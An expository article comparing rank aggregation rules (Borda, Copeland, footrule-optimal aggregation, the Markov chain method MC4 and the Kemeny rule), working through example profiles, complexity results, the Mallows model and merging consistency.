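# Comparing rank aggregation rules: Borda, Copeland, footrule and the Markov chain MC4

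## The problem and the concepts needed to compare rules

Rank aggregation combines several rankings of the same items into a single ranking. Elections with ranked ballots require it, as do skating competitions in which each judge ranks the skaters. Biologists need it when several studies rank the same genes by their apparent link to a disease and the laboratory can follow up only one list. In metasearch, a program sends a query to several search engines and merges the lists of pages they return.

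A rank aggregation rule is a fixed procedure for merging several rankings into one. Four rules are fast enough to run on long lists but often disagree with one another. Borda orders the items by average position, and Copeland orders them by number of majority wins. Footrule-optimal aggregation looks for the ranking that moves the items least in total from their positions in the input rankings, and MC4 follows a random walk that tends to move towards items a majority prefers. The setting affects how the rules compare. An election usually has many voters and few candidates. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001), in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, point out that metasearch has the opposite proportions, with a few engines and a great many pages. Search engines also return only their top few hundred results, so their lists overlap only partly, whereas most theorems in the field assume that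 every voter ranks every item.

### Profiles, majorities and cycles

A profile is the collection of input rankings, one from each voter. A voter is anything that supplies a ranking, such as a person, a search engine or a laboratory test. There are n voters and m items, and abc means the ranking with a first, b second and c third.

The majority graph of a profile has a point for each item and an arrow from x to y whenever more voters rank x above y than y above x. The margin of an arrow is the difference between these two numbers of voters. A Condorcet winner is an item that beats every other item in a pairwise majority vote, so it has arrows to all of them, and a Condorcet loser is an item that loses to every other item.

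Some profiles contain a majority cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with the standard example, three voters with the rankings abc, bca and cab. Voters 1 and 3 put a above b, voters 1 and 2 put b above c, and voters 2 and 3 put c above a. So a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one. Any ranking a rule returns for this profile will therefore contradict at least one of these majorities.

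Each voter's ranking can agree with at most two of the three arrows in a cycle of three. With n voters, the three majorities therefore contain at most 2n votes in total, so at least one of them includes no more than two thirds of the voters. A profile in which every majority exceeds two thirds therefore has no cycles. In the example above, each majority is exactly two thirds.

### Where an item stands and whom it beats

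Rules differ in what they take from a profile. Some use positional information, meaning the places an item occupies on the ballots. Others use pairwise information, meaning which items beat which. The two can point to different winners, as in a profile of 21 voters that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* uses to introduce the subject:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
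| 3 | abcd |
| 5 | acbd |
| 7 | bdca |
| 6 | cbda |

Item c is the Condorcet winner because it beats a by 13 to 8, b by 11 to 10 and d by 14 to 7. But b has a better average position, 1.90 against 2.19 for c, because all 21 voters place b above d and only 14 place c above d. In the eighteenth century, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet began the argument over whether an item like b or an item like c should win, and philosophers and voting theorists still disagree.

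Borda's average positions can also be computed from pairwise counts, so the two kinds of information are not entirely separate. An item's average position is one plus the total number of votes against it in all its pairwise contests divided by n. For b that gives 1 + (8 + 11 + 0)/21, or 1.90 again. Borda uses the size of each majority, which Copeland ignores. Footrule-optimal aggregation is further from the pairwise view because it needs the full table of how often each item occupies each place.

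Two profiles can have the same table of positions but opposite majorities. In the profile abc, bca, cab, every item stands once first, once second and once third. The same holds for acb, bac, cba, but all three majorities are reversed, so b beats a, c beats b and a beats c. A rule that uses only the table of positions must therefore give both profiles the same result.

### Two distances between rankings

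Two common distances measure how far a merged ranking departs from the ballots. The Kendall tau distance is the number of pairs of items that two rankings order differently. The footrule distance adds up, over all items, the absolute difference between an item's positions in the two rankings.

The rankings abc and bca disagree on the pairs a, b and a, c, and agree that b comes before c, so their Kendall tau distance is 2. Item a moves from first place to third, while b and c each move one place, so the footrule distance is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The Kendall tau distance also equals the minimum number of swaps of neighbouring items that turn one ranking into the other, here abc to bac to bca.

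For any two rankings, the footrule distance is at least the Kendall tau distance and at most twice as large, but the two distances can differ on which of two rankings is farther away. The Kendall tau distance from abc is 3 for cba and 2 for bca. The footrule distance from abc to cba is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, the same as to bca.

### The Kemeny rule as a yardstick

The Kemeny rule returns a ranking with the least total Kendall tau distance to the ballots. For the profile abc, bca, cab, the distances from abc to the ballots are 0, 2 and 2, a total of 4. By symmetry, bca and cab also total 4, while acb, bac and cba total 5 each. The three ballots therefore tie under the rule.

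The total disagreement can also be written in terms of majorities. On any pair of items, every output ranking disagrees with at least the smaller camp of voters. If it goes against the majority, it disagrees with the larger camp instead, which adds the margin of that arrow to the total. The total is therefore a constant, fixed by the profile, plus the margins of all the arrows that the ranking runs against. Among the sets of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle, the Kemeny rule overrules one with the smallest total margin. If there are no ties and no cycles to begin with, it overrules nothing and returns the majority order. In the 21-voter profile that order is cbda, with a total disagreement of 41. Borda's order there is bcad, with a total of 47, because it overrules the narrow majority for c over b and the 13 to 8 majority for d over a.

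Researchers have several reasons for measuring other rules against Kemeny's rule. Dwork and colleagues favour it because it can be interpreted precisely as the median of the input rankings, and because it satisfies the extended Condorcet criterion, which requires that if every item in a group beats every item outside it by majority, the whole group ranks above the others. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick showed in 1978 that it is essentially the only rule that treats all items alike, respects pairwise majorities in a suitable sense and is consistent when two groups of voters merge. The next subsection derives a statistical justification for it.

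A Kemeny ranking is hard to compute. With m items there are m! possible rankings, more than 3.6 million for ten items, and finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. This means that an algorithm that solved every case in time polynomial in the size of the input would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that the problem is NP-hard for profiles with any number of voters, and Dwork and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard even with four rankings. They started from the problem of deleting the fewest arrows from a directed graph so that no cycle remains, which was already known to be NP-hard. They split every arrow into two half-arrows by putting a new item in the middle, which does not change the answer. They then wrote four rankings of the old and new items. Three of the four rankings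 order the two ends of each half-arrow in its direction, and every other pair splits two to two. A Kemeny ranking of these four rankings yields a smallest set of arrows to delete.

This construction depends on ties, which cannot occur with an odd number of voters. The case of three rankings stayed open for 25 years. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, settled it with a reduction from the problem of splitting a network's points into two sides with as many links as possible between them. Each point becomes a block of six groups of items whose majorities allow exactly two orders with the least disagreement, one for each side. Each link adds two more items, which add less disagreement when the ends of the link are on different sides. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found the reduction. Peters then simplified it with help from AI models and had it formalised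 in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Madarasi (2026) proved the same result independently in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. The paper also shows that if every majority contains more than two thirds of the voters, there are no cycles and the majority order is the unique Kemeny ranking. The problem is NP-hard if majorities of exactly two thirds are allowed. With one voter, that voter's ranking is optimal. With two, any ranking that keeps the order of every pair on which both voters agree is optimal, including either input. The problem is hard for every fixed number of voters from three up.

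Computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard in the worst case, but a researcher can still compute it exactly for a small profile and use it as a benchmark. For long lists, the Kemeny rule is mostly a standard that faster rules approximate.

### The Mallows model

In many applications it makes sense to suppose that a true order exists and that each voter reports it with errors. The usual model of such errors goes back to Colin Mallows in 1957. It has a central ranking, here called r*, and a dispersion parameter phi between 0 and 1. The probability that a voter submits the ranking r is

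P(r) = phi^d(r, r*) / Z,

where d is the Kendall tau distance and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each pair that a ballot orders wrongly multiplies its probability by phi. *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (2024) gives the constant as Z = (1 + phi)(1 + phi + phi²) … (1 + phi + … + phi^(m−1)). With three items and the true order abc, the probabilities work out as follows:

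| Ballot | Wrong pairs | phi = 0 | phi = 0.1 | phi = 0.5 | phi = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.381 | 0.167 |
| acb, bac (each) | 1 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.190 | 0.167 |
| bca, cab (each) | 2 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.095 | 0.167 |
| cba | 3 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.048 | 0.167 |

Near phi = 0, almost every voter reports the true order. At phi = 1, all six rankings are equally likely, so the ballots carry no information about the true order. If two items are adjacent in the true order, a voter ranks them correctly relative to each other with probability 1/(1 + phi), which is 2/3 at phi = 0.5.

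The same value of phi produces very different ballots in simulations with different numbers of items. At phi = 0.5, a voter reports the entire true order 38% of the time with three items and about 0.3% of the time with ten.

The model also gives a statistical argument for the Kemeny rule. If voters err independently, the probability of a whole profile is the product of the individual ballot probabilities, which is phi raised to the total Kendall tau distance between the ballots and r*, divided by Z to the power n. For any phi strictly between 0 and 1, this probability is largest when the total distance is smallest, so a Kemeny ranking is a maximum likelihood estimate of the true order. The argument depends on the model, which does not fit voters who copy one another or who confuse some pairs more readily than others.

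### Rankings, winners and Arrow's theorem

A voting method can return a ranking of all the items, or only a winner or a set of tied winners. A ranking also gives a winner, the item at the top, but a theorem about the ranking may not hold for the winner. The difficulty of the computation can also differ. Madarasi shows that deciding whether a given item comes first in some Kemeny ranking of three ballots is complete for a complexity class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is larger. Rank aggregation is about the full ranking, whereas much of voting theory, including many results on strategic voting, is about winners.

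Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more items, no rule that accepts every possible profile and always returns an ordering can meet all three of these conditions: it places x above y whenever all voters do, it orders each pair of items using only the voters' preferences on that pair, and it does not simply follow one voter. Borda and the Kemeny rule both violate the second condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, so a change in how voters rank a third item can reverse the order of two others.

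### A short history

The French Academy of Sciences published Borda's memoir on elections in its volume for 1781, and later elected its own members by his method for some years. Condorcet's 1785 essay on majority decisions contained the pairwise criterion named after him and the cycle that limits it. The field then moved slowly until 1951, when Arrow published his theorem and Arthur Copeland proposed, in an unpublished seminar paper at the University of Michigan, ordering candidates by their pairwise majority wins. Ramon Llull had described a version of that count in 1299. John Kemeny introduced his rule in 1959 in "Mathematics without numbers".

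Dwork and colleagues applied these ideas to web search in 2001. They wanted a metasearch engine that would resist spam, meaning pages whose creators had manipulated one or two search engines into ranking them far too high. Because the Kemeny ranking was infeasible to compute for lists of that length, they introduced a fast method for footrule-optimal aggregation and four rules based on random walks, the last of which was MC4.

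## How the four rules compute a ranking

Three ballots on five items are enough to make the rules disagree. Voter 1 submits abcde, voter 2 submits bcdea and voter 3 submits eabcd. Voter 2 differs from voter 1 only in moving a from the top to the bottom, and voter 3 differs only in moving e from the bottom to the top.

In the majority graph, a beats b, c and d; b beats c, d and e; c beats d and e; and d beats e. These nine arrows all fit the order abcde. The tenth does not, because voters 2 and 3 both place e above a. Any ranking with e above a must place each of b, c and d above a or below e, and either placement overrules a two-to-one majority. Such a ranking therefore overrules at least three majorities, while abcde overrules only one. The Kemeny rule returns abcde, with no ties.

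| Item | Positions on the three ballots | Average position | Median position | Borda points | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 5, 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| b | 2, 1, 3 | 2.00 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| c | 3, 2, 4 | 3.00 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| d | 4, 3, 5 | 4.00 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| e | 5, 4, 1 | 3.33 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

### Borda and Copeland

Borda gives an item one point for every item below it on a ballot and adds up the points over all ballots. Item b gets 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 points and a gets 4 + 0 + 3 = 7. The full order is baced. An item's points equal n times the difference between m and its average position, so sorting by points gives the same order as sorting by average position. Borda puts b above a although two of the three voters prefer a, because voter 2 ranks b first and a last, a difference of four points. Similarly, e finishes above d although two voters prefer d, because voter 3 ranks e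 first.

Under Copeland, items a and b have three majority wins each, c has two, and d and e have one each. Copeland ignores margins, so b's unanimous win over c counts the same as a's narrow win over b. Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues subtract losses from wins in *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026). This gives scores of 2, 2, 0, −2 and −2 here. When no contest is tied, it always produces the same order as counting wins.

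The count ties a with b and d with e, so four rankings fit it: abcde, bacde, abced and baced. Such ties are common under Copeland because a score can take only a few values. Le Caillec and colleagues break them by a fixed arbitrary rule, such as the items' index numbers. Wang, Alfaro and Bengs (2025), in *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking*, keep them because they are predicting how a person would order a set of labels, and the true order may itself contain ties. They also make ties more likely by letting an item win a contest only if its share of the votes exceeds one half by a set margin.

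### Footrule-optimal aggregation as an assignment problem

Each item's contribution to the footrule distance depends only on its own place in the output. The cost of putting item x in place p is

W(x, p) = the sum over all voters of |x's position on the ballot − p|.

Item a, at positions 1, 5 and 2, would cost 0 + 4 + 1 = 5 in first place and 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 in second. The whole table is:

| Item | 1st place | 2nd place | 3rd place | 4th place | 5th place |
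|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| b | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| c | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| d | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| e | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

A ranking picks one cell from each row and each column, and its total footrule distance to the ballots is the sum of the five cells. Finding the choice with the smallest sum is the assignment problem, also known as minimum-cost matching, which standard algorithms solve exactly in polynomial time. Dwork and colleagues made this reduction for rankings. Farnoud, Touri and Milenkovic (2012), in *Nonuniform Vote Aggregation Algorithms*, point out that the same method minimises any distance that is a sum over items of some function of each item's positions in the two rankings. The Kendall tau distance does not have this form, because whether a ranking and a ballot agree on a pair of items depends on the positions of both items.

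For the five items, the smallest values in the rows add up to 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 14, but they leave first and last place empty. Putting an item first adds at least 1 to its smallest value, and only a and b add exactly 1. Putting an item last also adds at least 1, and only d and e add exactly 1. The minimum is therefore 16, and four rankings reach it: a and b in either order, then c, then d and e in either order. These are the same four rankings that Copeland leaves open on this profile.

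Each row of the table is lowest at the item's median position, because the median minimises a sum of absolute differences. If the medians are all different and fill the places 1 to m, every item can take the place where its row is lowest, and Dwork and colleagues note that ordering the items by median is then footrule-optimal. Here the medians are 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, so a and b are both lowest at second place, and d and e at fourth. The medians alone therefore don't give a full ranking, and the assignment step is needed.

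The mean minimises the sum of squared differences, whereas the median minimises the sum of absolute differences. Le Caillec and colleagues note that the Borda ranking likewise minimises the total squared displacement from the ballots. If voter 2 had placed item a third instead of last, its average position would have fallen from 2.67 to 2, but its median would have stayed at 2.

### MC4 as a random walk

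MC4 uses a random walk over the items. At item x, the walk picks an item y uniformly at random from all m items, including x. If a majority of voters rank y above x, it moves to y, and otherwise it stays at x. From c in the example, it moves to a or b with probability 1/5 each and stays at c with probability 3/5. Over a long run, the share of time spent at each item settles at a fixed value, and these shares form the stationary distribution. MC4 sorts the items by these shares, largest first.

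An equation for the shares follows from the fact that they no longer change. Write p(x) for the share of x and L(x) for the number of items that beat x. The walk leaves x when it picks one of those L(x) items, so probability p(x) · L(x)/m flows out of x in each step. It enters x from every item y that x beats, and each contributes p(y)/m. The two flows must be equal, and the factor 1/m cancels:

p(x) · L(x) = the sum of p(y) over all items y that x beats.

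Freund and Williamson (2018), in *Rank Aggregation*, prove this as a lemma and draw a corollary from it: if x beats everything that y beats and at least one item more, MC4 ranks x above y. For the five items the equations are

p(a) = p(b) + p(c) + p(d)
p(b) = p(c) + p(d) + p(e)
2p(c) = p(d) + p(e)
3p(d) = p(e)
3p(e) = p(a)

If p(d) is 1, the last two lines give p(e) = 3 and p(a) = 9, and then p(c) = 2 and p(b) = 6. These values also satisfy the first line, since 6 + 2 + 1 = 9. They add up to 21, so the shares are 9/21 for a, 6/21 for b, 3/21 for e, 2/21 for c and 1/21 for d, and MC4 returns abecd.

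Item e has one majority win and c has two, yet e finishes above c. Its one win is over a, where the walk spends 43% of its time, and since e is the only item that beats a, every departure from a leads to e. Item c receives the walk only from d and e, where it spends 19% of its time between them. The table follows the probabilities from a start at a random item:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
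| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After 1 step | 28% | 28% | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| After 2 steps | 34.4% | 31.2% | 16.8% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| After 3 steps | 38.6% | 31.8% | 13.6% | 5.0% | 11.0% |
| After 4 steps | 40.9% | 31.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 12.1% |
| Stationary | 42.9% | 28.6% | 9.5% | 4.8% | 14.3% |

After one step, MC4 gives the same order as Copeland, including the same two ties. The second step breaks the ties by putting *a* ahead of *b* and *e* ahead of *d*. By the fourth step, *e* has also passed *c*.

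Dwork and colleagues wanted this behaviour. They thought a win over a strong item should count for more than a win over a weak one, as it would in a sports league where teams play schedules of unequal difficulty. The drawback is that e climbs in the example only because of the arrow from e to a, the one majority that the Kemeny rule overrules, even though two of the three voters place c above e. Freund and Williamson construct larger profiles in which an item with a single win, over a strong opponent, finishes above items that beat a fixed fraction of the field.

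### The other three chains

MC4 is the last of four Markov chain methods that rank items by the stationary distribution of a random walk over them. The other three use the ballots differently.

- In MC1 the next item comes uniformly from a pool that contains, for each ballot, x and everything above x on that ballot. An item that several voters rank above x is in the pool several times.
- MC2 first picks a ballot at random and then picks an item uniformly from x and the items above it on that ballot. Dwork and colleagues consider it the chain that best represents minority views, because each ballot has the same chance of directing the next step.
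- MC3 picks a ballot at random and then any item on it, and moves if that ballot places the item above x.

In MC3, a single randomly chosen ballot decides each move, whereas in MC4 the majority does. The chance of moving from x to y in MC3 therefore grows with the number of ballots that rank y above x, so the size of each majority matters, as it does in Borda. Dwork and colleagues note that if the walk starts at a random item and takes one step, sorting the items by their resulting probabilities gives the Borda order. In the example, these probabilities are 21/75 for b, 17/75 for a, 15/75 for c, 13/75 for e and 9/75 for d. The same calculation for MC4 gives each item a probability of 1/m + (wins − losses)/m², which produces Copeland's order.

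MC3 extends Borda and MC4 extends Copeland, in that the first step of each walk gives the older rule's ranking. Later steps weight each win by the standing of the beaten item, which can change the order. On the five items, the stationary probabilities under MC3 are 66/171 for b, 45/171 for a, 27/171 for e, 22/171 for c and 11/171 for d, so e passes c under MC3 as well.

When every voter ranks every item, the balance equations of MC1 are those of MC3 with each item's share divided by its average position. An item's stationary share under MC1 is therefore its share under MC3 multiplied by its average position and rescaled, which helps items with poor positions. Dwork and colleagues state that one step of MC2 from a random start sorts the items by the geometric mean of their positions, but the match is only approximate. With four items and two ballots, an item placed first and fourth has the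 same geometric mean as one placed second twice, but the chain puts the item placed first and fourth ahead.

Implementations number the chains differently. In *Markov chain based rank aggregation*, the manual page for an R package, Lin uses the name MC2 for the majority-rule chain that Dwork and colleagues call MC4.

### Restarts and chains that are not connected

The balance equation determines the whole ranking only if the walk can get from every item to every other. It can in the five-item profile, because the arrows a to b to c to d to e to a form a cycle through all the items. In many profiles it cannot. For example, no item beats c in the earlier 21-voter profile, so the walk never leaves c once it gets there. Item c ends with a share of 1 and b, d and a each end with 0, which leaves those three tied.

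To handle this, Dwork and colleagues take the group of items where the walk ends up, rank it first, delete it, and repeat the process on the remaining items. On the 21 ballots, the procedure finds c, then b, then d, then a, which is the majority order. If the walk can end up in two or more separate groups, depending on where it starts, they order the groups by total probability. Where no comparisons connect two sets of items, the method gives no reason to put either set first.

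The more common remedy in software is a restart probability, often called teleportation, as in Google's PageRank algorithm for scoring web pages. At each step, with a small probability δ, the walk ignores the ballots and jumps to an item chosen uniformly from all m. Overall, the walk then moves to each majority-preferred item with probability 1/m and to each other item with probability δ/m. It can now reach every item, so every item has a positive share. With δ = 0.15, the shares of c, b, d and a in the 21-voter profile are 0.69, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.05, and a single run gives the majority order.

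DeConde, Hawley and colleagues (2006), in *Combining Results of Microarray Experiments*, set MC4's random-jump probability to 0.15 when merging lists of genes, and Lin's package has the same default. Ali and Meila (2011), in *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, mention 1/7 as a common value in PageRank programs. The comparison in Ali and Meila's printed formula is backwards, so code that follows it would send the walk from the preferred item to the one it beats.

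The value of δ can change the ranking, because restarts dilute the effect of beating a strong opponent. On the five-item profile at δ = 0.15, the shares of a, b, e, c and d are 0.360, 0.283, 0.138, 0.137 and 0.081, so e leads c by less than a thousandth. At δ = 0.16, c leads e by 0.140 to 0.138, and MC4 returns abced. Two MC4 programs that use different values of δ can therefore rank the same ballots differently.

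Freund and Williamson show that when δ exceeds 1 − 1/(2m + 1), which is 10/11 for five items, MC4 always returns an order that Copeland could also return, so the chain only breaks Copeland's ties. For smaller δ, they prove only that an item finishes above another if it has more than 1/δ² times as many wins. At δ = 0.15 this is more than 44 times as many, so the result is uninformative for short lists. With no restarts, no multiple is large enough to guarantee that the item with more wins finishes higher.

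Wang and colleagues used neither remedy. They ran MC4 without restarts and treated items with equal shares as tied, and found that it often returned one clear top group and lumped the remaining items into a few large groups. A walk that enters a top group and never leaves would produce this pattern, because every item below that group would get a share of zero.

### Tied contests

With an even number of voters, a contest between two items can end in a tie. On the four ballots abc, abc, bca and cab, item a beats b three to one, b beats c three to one, and a and c tie two to two.

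Implementations of Copeland score the draw between a and c in at least three ways. Ali and Meila count only strict wins, so a, b and c score 1, 1 and 0, and a and b are tied. Wang and colleagues award half a point each for the draw, so the scores are 1.5, 1 and 0.5 and the order is abc. Freund and Williamson, in introducing the rule, credit an item with every opponent it beats or equals, so the scores are 2, 1 and 1, and b and c are tied. Of the three, only the half-point version always gives the same ranking as subtracting losses from wins.

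MC4 has the same ambiguity. If the walk moves only on a strict majority, it stops at a, and the repetition procedure returns abc. DeConde and colleagues and Wang and colleagues count 50% as a majority, so their walks also move between a and c in both directions. Without restarts, the stationary probabilities are then 1/2 for a and 1/4 each for b and c. The draw with a makes c equal to b, although three of the four voters prefer b to c.

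### Lists that rank only some of the items

Dwork and colleagues collected the top 100 results from seven search engines for a set of queries. On average, a query produced about 423 different pages, of which 284 appeared in only one engine's list and fewer than two appeared in all seven.

Borda needs a score even for items a voter did not rank. One proposal splits the leftover points equally among them. If a voter lists only a and b out of five items, a gets 4 points, b gets 3, and the other three split the remaining 2 + 1 + 0 points, getting 1 each. Dwork and colleagues object that every way of scoring unlisted items gives bad results in some cases. Ali and Meila avoid the question by adding the missing pages to the end of each list in random order. Every method can then be applied, but the random order adds noise to the search engines' rankings.

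Footrule-optimal aggregation becomes NP-hard when lists rank only some of the items, as Dwork and colleagues show for the natural extension, which compares each list with the output restricted to that list's items. Lists of two items show why. Each is an arrow from one item to the other, and it adds 0 to the total distance if the output keeps its order and 2 if the output reverses it. The best output therefore reverses as few arrows as possible, and finding it is the arrow-deletion problem used in the hardness proof for the Kemeny rule.

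They replace it with scaled footrule aggregation, which returns to the assignment problem by comparing relative positions. The cost of putting item x in place p is the sum, over the lists that contain x, of

|x's position on the list / the length of the list − p/m|.

Scaled footrule divides a page's place on a list by the length of the list, so second place on a list of four and fifth place on a list of ten both count as 0.5. If each list has 100 pages and there are 423 pages in all, a page in tenth place on one list is drawn towards place 42 in the output. Absence from the other lists does not lower the page's position, because the rule has no penalty for it. The scaling also treats the last page of a top-100 list as if it belonged at the bottom of the output, even though the engine ranked it above millions of pages that it did not return. Scaled footrule is therefore a heuristic, and the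 guarantees for footrule on complete lists do not apply to it.

The Markov chains need less adjustment for incomplete lists. MC4 decides each contest using only the lists that contain both items, and the walk links items that share no list through chains of other items. For pairs that share no list, DeConde and colleagues set the preference to one half in each direction. However, a majority may consist of one list. If only one engine returns a page and ranks it first, that page beats the other 99 pages on the list with a single vote. MC4's protection against spam through majority voting therefore depends on the lists overlapping.

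### A pass that repairs the output

Dwork and colleagues recommend finishing any of these methods with a step they call local Kemenization. This step adds the items one at a time to the bottom of a new list, in the order of the initial ranking. Each new item keeps moving up past the item directly above it as long as a majority of the input rankings place the new item higher.

Starting from MC4's abecd, the pass adds a, b and e without moving them. Item c enters below e, moves above it and stops below b. Item d then enters below e, moves above it and stops below c. The result is abcde, the Kemeny ranking. Borda's baced also ends as abcde, after a passes b and d passes e. The pass swaps two items only if a majority prefers the new order, so it never increases the total disagreement with the ballots. But it compares only neighbours, so in general it can stop at a ranking that is not a Kemeny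 ranking.

### Running times

For complete rankings the amount of work depends on what a rule has to read from the ballots.

| Rule | What it needs | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | each item's total points | nm, and a sort |
| Copeland | the majority graph | nm², and a sort |
| Footrule-optimal | the cost of each item in each place | nm² for the costs, then m³ for the assignment |
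| MC4 | the majority graph | nm² for the graph, then m² for each multiplication, or m³ for an exact solution |

The rules require very different amounts of computation on long lists. Ali and Meila's web data had 4 engines and about 315 pages per query, which means about 1,300 ballot entries for Borda, 400,000 pairwise comparisons for Copeland and 31 million operations for footrule's assignment problem. In their timings, Borda was about ten times as fast as Copeland, and footrule was among the slowest of the 104 algorithms and combinations they tried. They ran MC4 in a different programming language from most of the others, so its measured time is only a rough guide.

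Programs usually approximate the MC4 shares by starting from equal shares and multiplying repeatedly by the table of transition probabilities, as in the table of steps above, until the shares stop changing. With a restart probability of 0.15, each multiplication shrinks the remaining error to at most 85% of its previous size, whatever the number of items. A little over 200 multiplications therefore guarantee an error near 10⁻¹⁵, the threshold in Lin's package, and far fewer are usually enough to determine the order.

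Dwork and colleagues suggest a faster method for finding only the first few results. After preparing the lists, a program simulates the walk, and at each step it picks a random page and looks it up on every list. About m steps usually identify the top items, so the total work is proportional to nm, the size of the input, as it is for adding up Borda points.

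## Merging two groups of voters

Borda totals are sums over voters, so two halves of an electorate can count their ballots separately and add the totals. If both halves produce the same ranking, the whole electorate does too. Some ranking rules lack this property, and many theorems that single out one rule assume it.

Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, call a rule with this property consistent, while Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, call the property reinforcement. "Merging consistency" is a less ambiguous name, because "consistent" has two other meanings in this field. Statistical consistency means the output approaches a true order as noisy ballots accumulate. A Condorcet-consistent rule puts a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. Copeland is Condorcet-consistent but not merging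 consistent, while Borda is merging consistent but not Condorcet-consistent.

### The definition when rankings tie

The exact definition has to allow for ties. Let f(P) be the set of rankings that a rule returns for a profile P, and let P + Q be the profile containing all the voters of P and Q. The rule is merging consistent if, whenever f(P) and f(Q) have at least one ranking in common,

f(P + Q) = f(P) ∩ f(Q).

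The merged electorate must return every ranking that both groups returned, and no others. For example, if one group returns abc and bac and the other returns abc and acb, the merged electorate must return only abc. If the groups have no ranking in common, the definition doesn't restrict the merged result.

### Why Borda, footrule and Kemeny satisfy it

Footrule-optimal aggregation and the Kemeny rule both return the rankings with the smallest total distance to the ballots. Suppose the smallest total is c in one group and d in the other. When the groups merge, a ranking's two totals add, so no ranking can have a total below c + d. A ranking that is optimal in both groups has a total of exactly c + d, and any other ranking has a larger total. So if the groups share at least one optimal ranking, the optimal rankings for the merged group are exactly the shared ones. The same proof covers Borda,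 because a Borda ranking minimises the total squared displacement from the ballots.

The proof relies on the distances being summed. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) extends the result to every rule that minimises a sum of distances, and finds that it fails for rules that minimise the largest distance to any one voter. For example, if one group is a single voter who submits acb, such a rule returns acb. If the other group is two voters who submit abc and cba, the rule returns four rankings, including acb, each at most two swaps from either voter. When the groups are merged, acb is still at most two swaps from every voter, but so are bac and cab, so the rule returns all three instead of acb alone.

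### Why Copeland and MC4 fail

Suppose group 1 has six voters, two each with the rankings abc, bca and cab. Their majorities form a cycle: a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by four to two. Group 2 has five voters, three with abc and two with bca. In this group, a beats both b and c by three to two, and all five voters rank b above c.

| Rule | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
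| Borda | all six rankings | bac | bac |
| Footrule-optimal | all six rankings | abc | abc |
| Kemeny | abc, bca, cab | abc | abc |
| Copeland | all six rankings | abc | all six rankings |
| MC4 | all six rankings | abc | all six rankings |

In the merged electorate a beats b by 7 to 4, b beats c by 9 to 2, and c beats a by 6 to 5, which is the same majority cycle as in group 1. Every item has one win under Copeland, and the MC4 walk spends a third of its time at each item, with or without restarts. Both rules therefore return all six rankings, whereas merging consistency requires abc alone. Under Borda, group 1 adds 6 points to every item, so the totals rise from 6, 7 and 2 to 12, 13 and 8 and the order stays the same. Under footrule, group 1 adds 16 to the total distance of every ranking, so the optimal rankings do not change.

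Copeland and MC4 can also fail in the opposite direction, when merging two tied groups produces a single ranking. Suppose one group of seven voters casts three ballots abc, two bca and two cab, and another group of five casts two acb, one cba and two bac. Each group has a majority cycle, so both rules return all six rankings for each. The two cycles run in opposite directions, and when the groups are merged, the twelve voters prefer a to b, b to c and a to c by 7 to 5 each. Both rules then return only abc.

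The same failure affects every rule that treats all items alike, uses only the majority graph and returns the majority order when there is no cycle. Suppose such a rule returns some ranking r for group 1. Rotating the labels of the three items leaves the cycle unchanged, so the rule must also return the two rankings obtained by rotating the labels in r. It therefore returns at least three rankings. Now add one voter who submits r. The rule returns r for this voter alone, so merging consistency requires it to return only r for all seven voters. But every majority in group 1 has a margin of two, so one ballot cannot reverse any of them. The majority graph is unchanged, and the rule still returns at least three rankings. To pass the test, a rule would have to use the sizes of the majorities or the positions of items on the ballots.

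### The theorems that single out rules

The oldest of these theorems concern rules that return winners. Such a rule has merging consistency if, whenever two groups have some winning items in common, the merged group's winners are exactly those items. Smith in 1973 and Young in 1975 showed, in slightly different settings, that any rule with this property that treats all voters alike and all items alike is a scoring rule, which gives each item a fixed number of points for its place on each ballot. Young's version allows a second set of points to break ties left by the first, a third to break the remaining ties, and so on. Adding continuity excludes these extra sets of points by requiring that enough copies of one group outweigh any other group.

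Young had singled out Borda in 1974 with two further conditions. Faithfulness requires the rule to elect a lone voter's first choice. Cancellation requires all items to tie when every pairwise contest is a tie, and it forces Borda's points to be evenly spaced. Suppose a rule for three items gives 2 points for first place, w for second and 0 for third. With the ballots abc and cba, every pairwise contest is tied one to one. Items a and c get 2 points each and b gets 2w, so all three tie only if w is 1. Nitzan and Rubinstein proved a similar theorem in 1981 for Borda as a way to produce a full ranking. They replaced faithfulness with a monotonicity condition, which requires that support for an item help it, and allowed voters to hold cyclic preferences.

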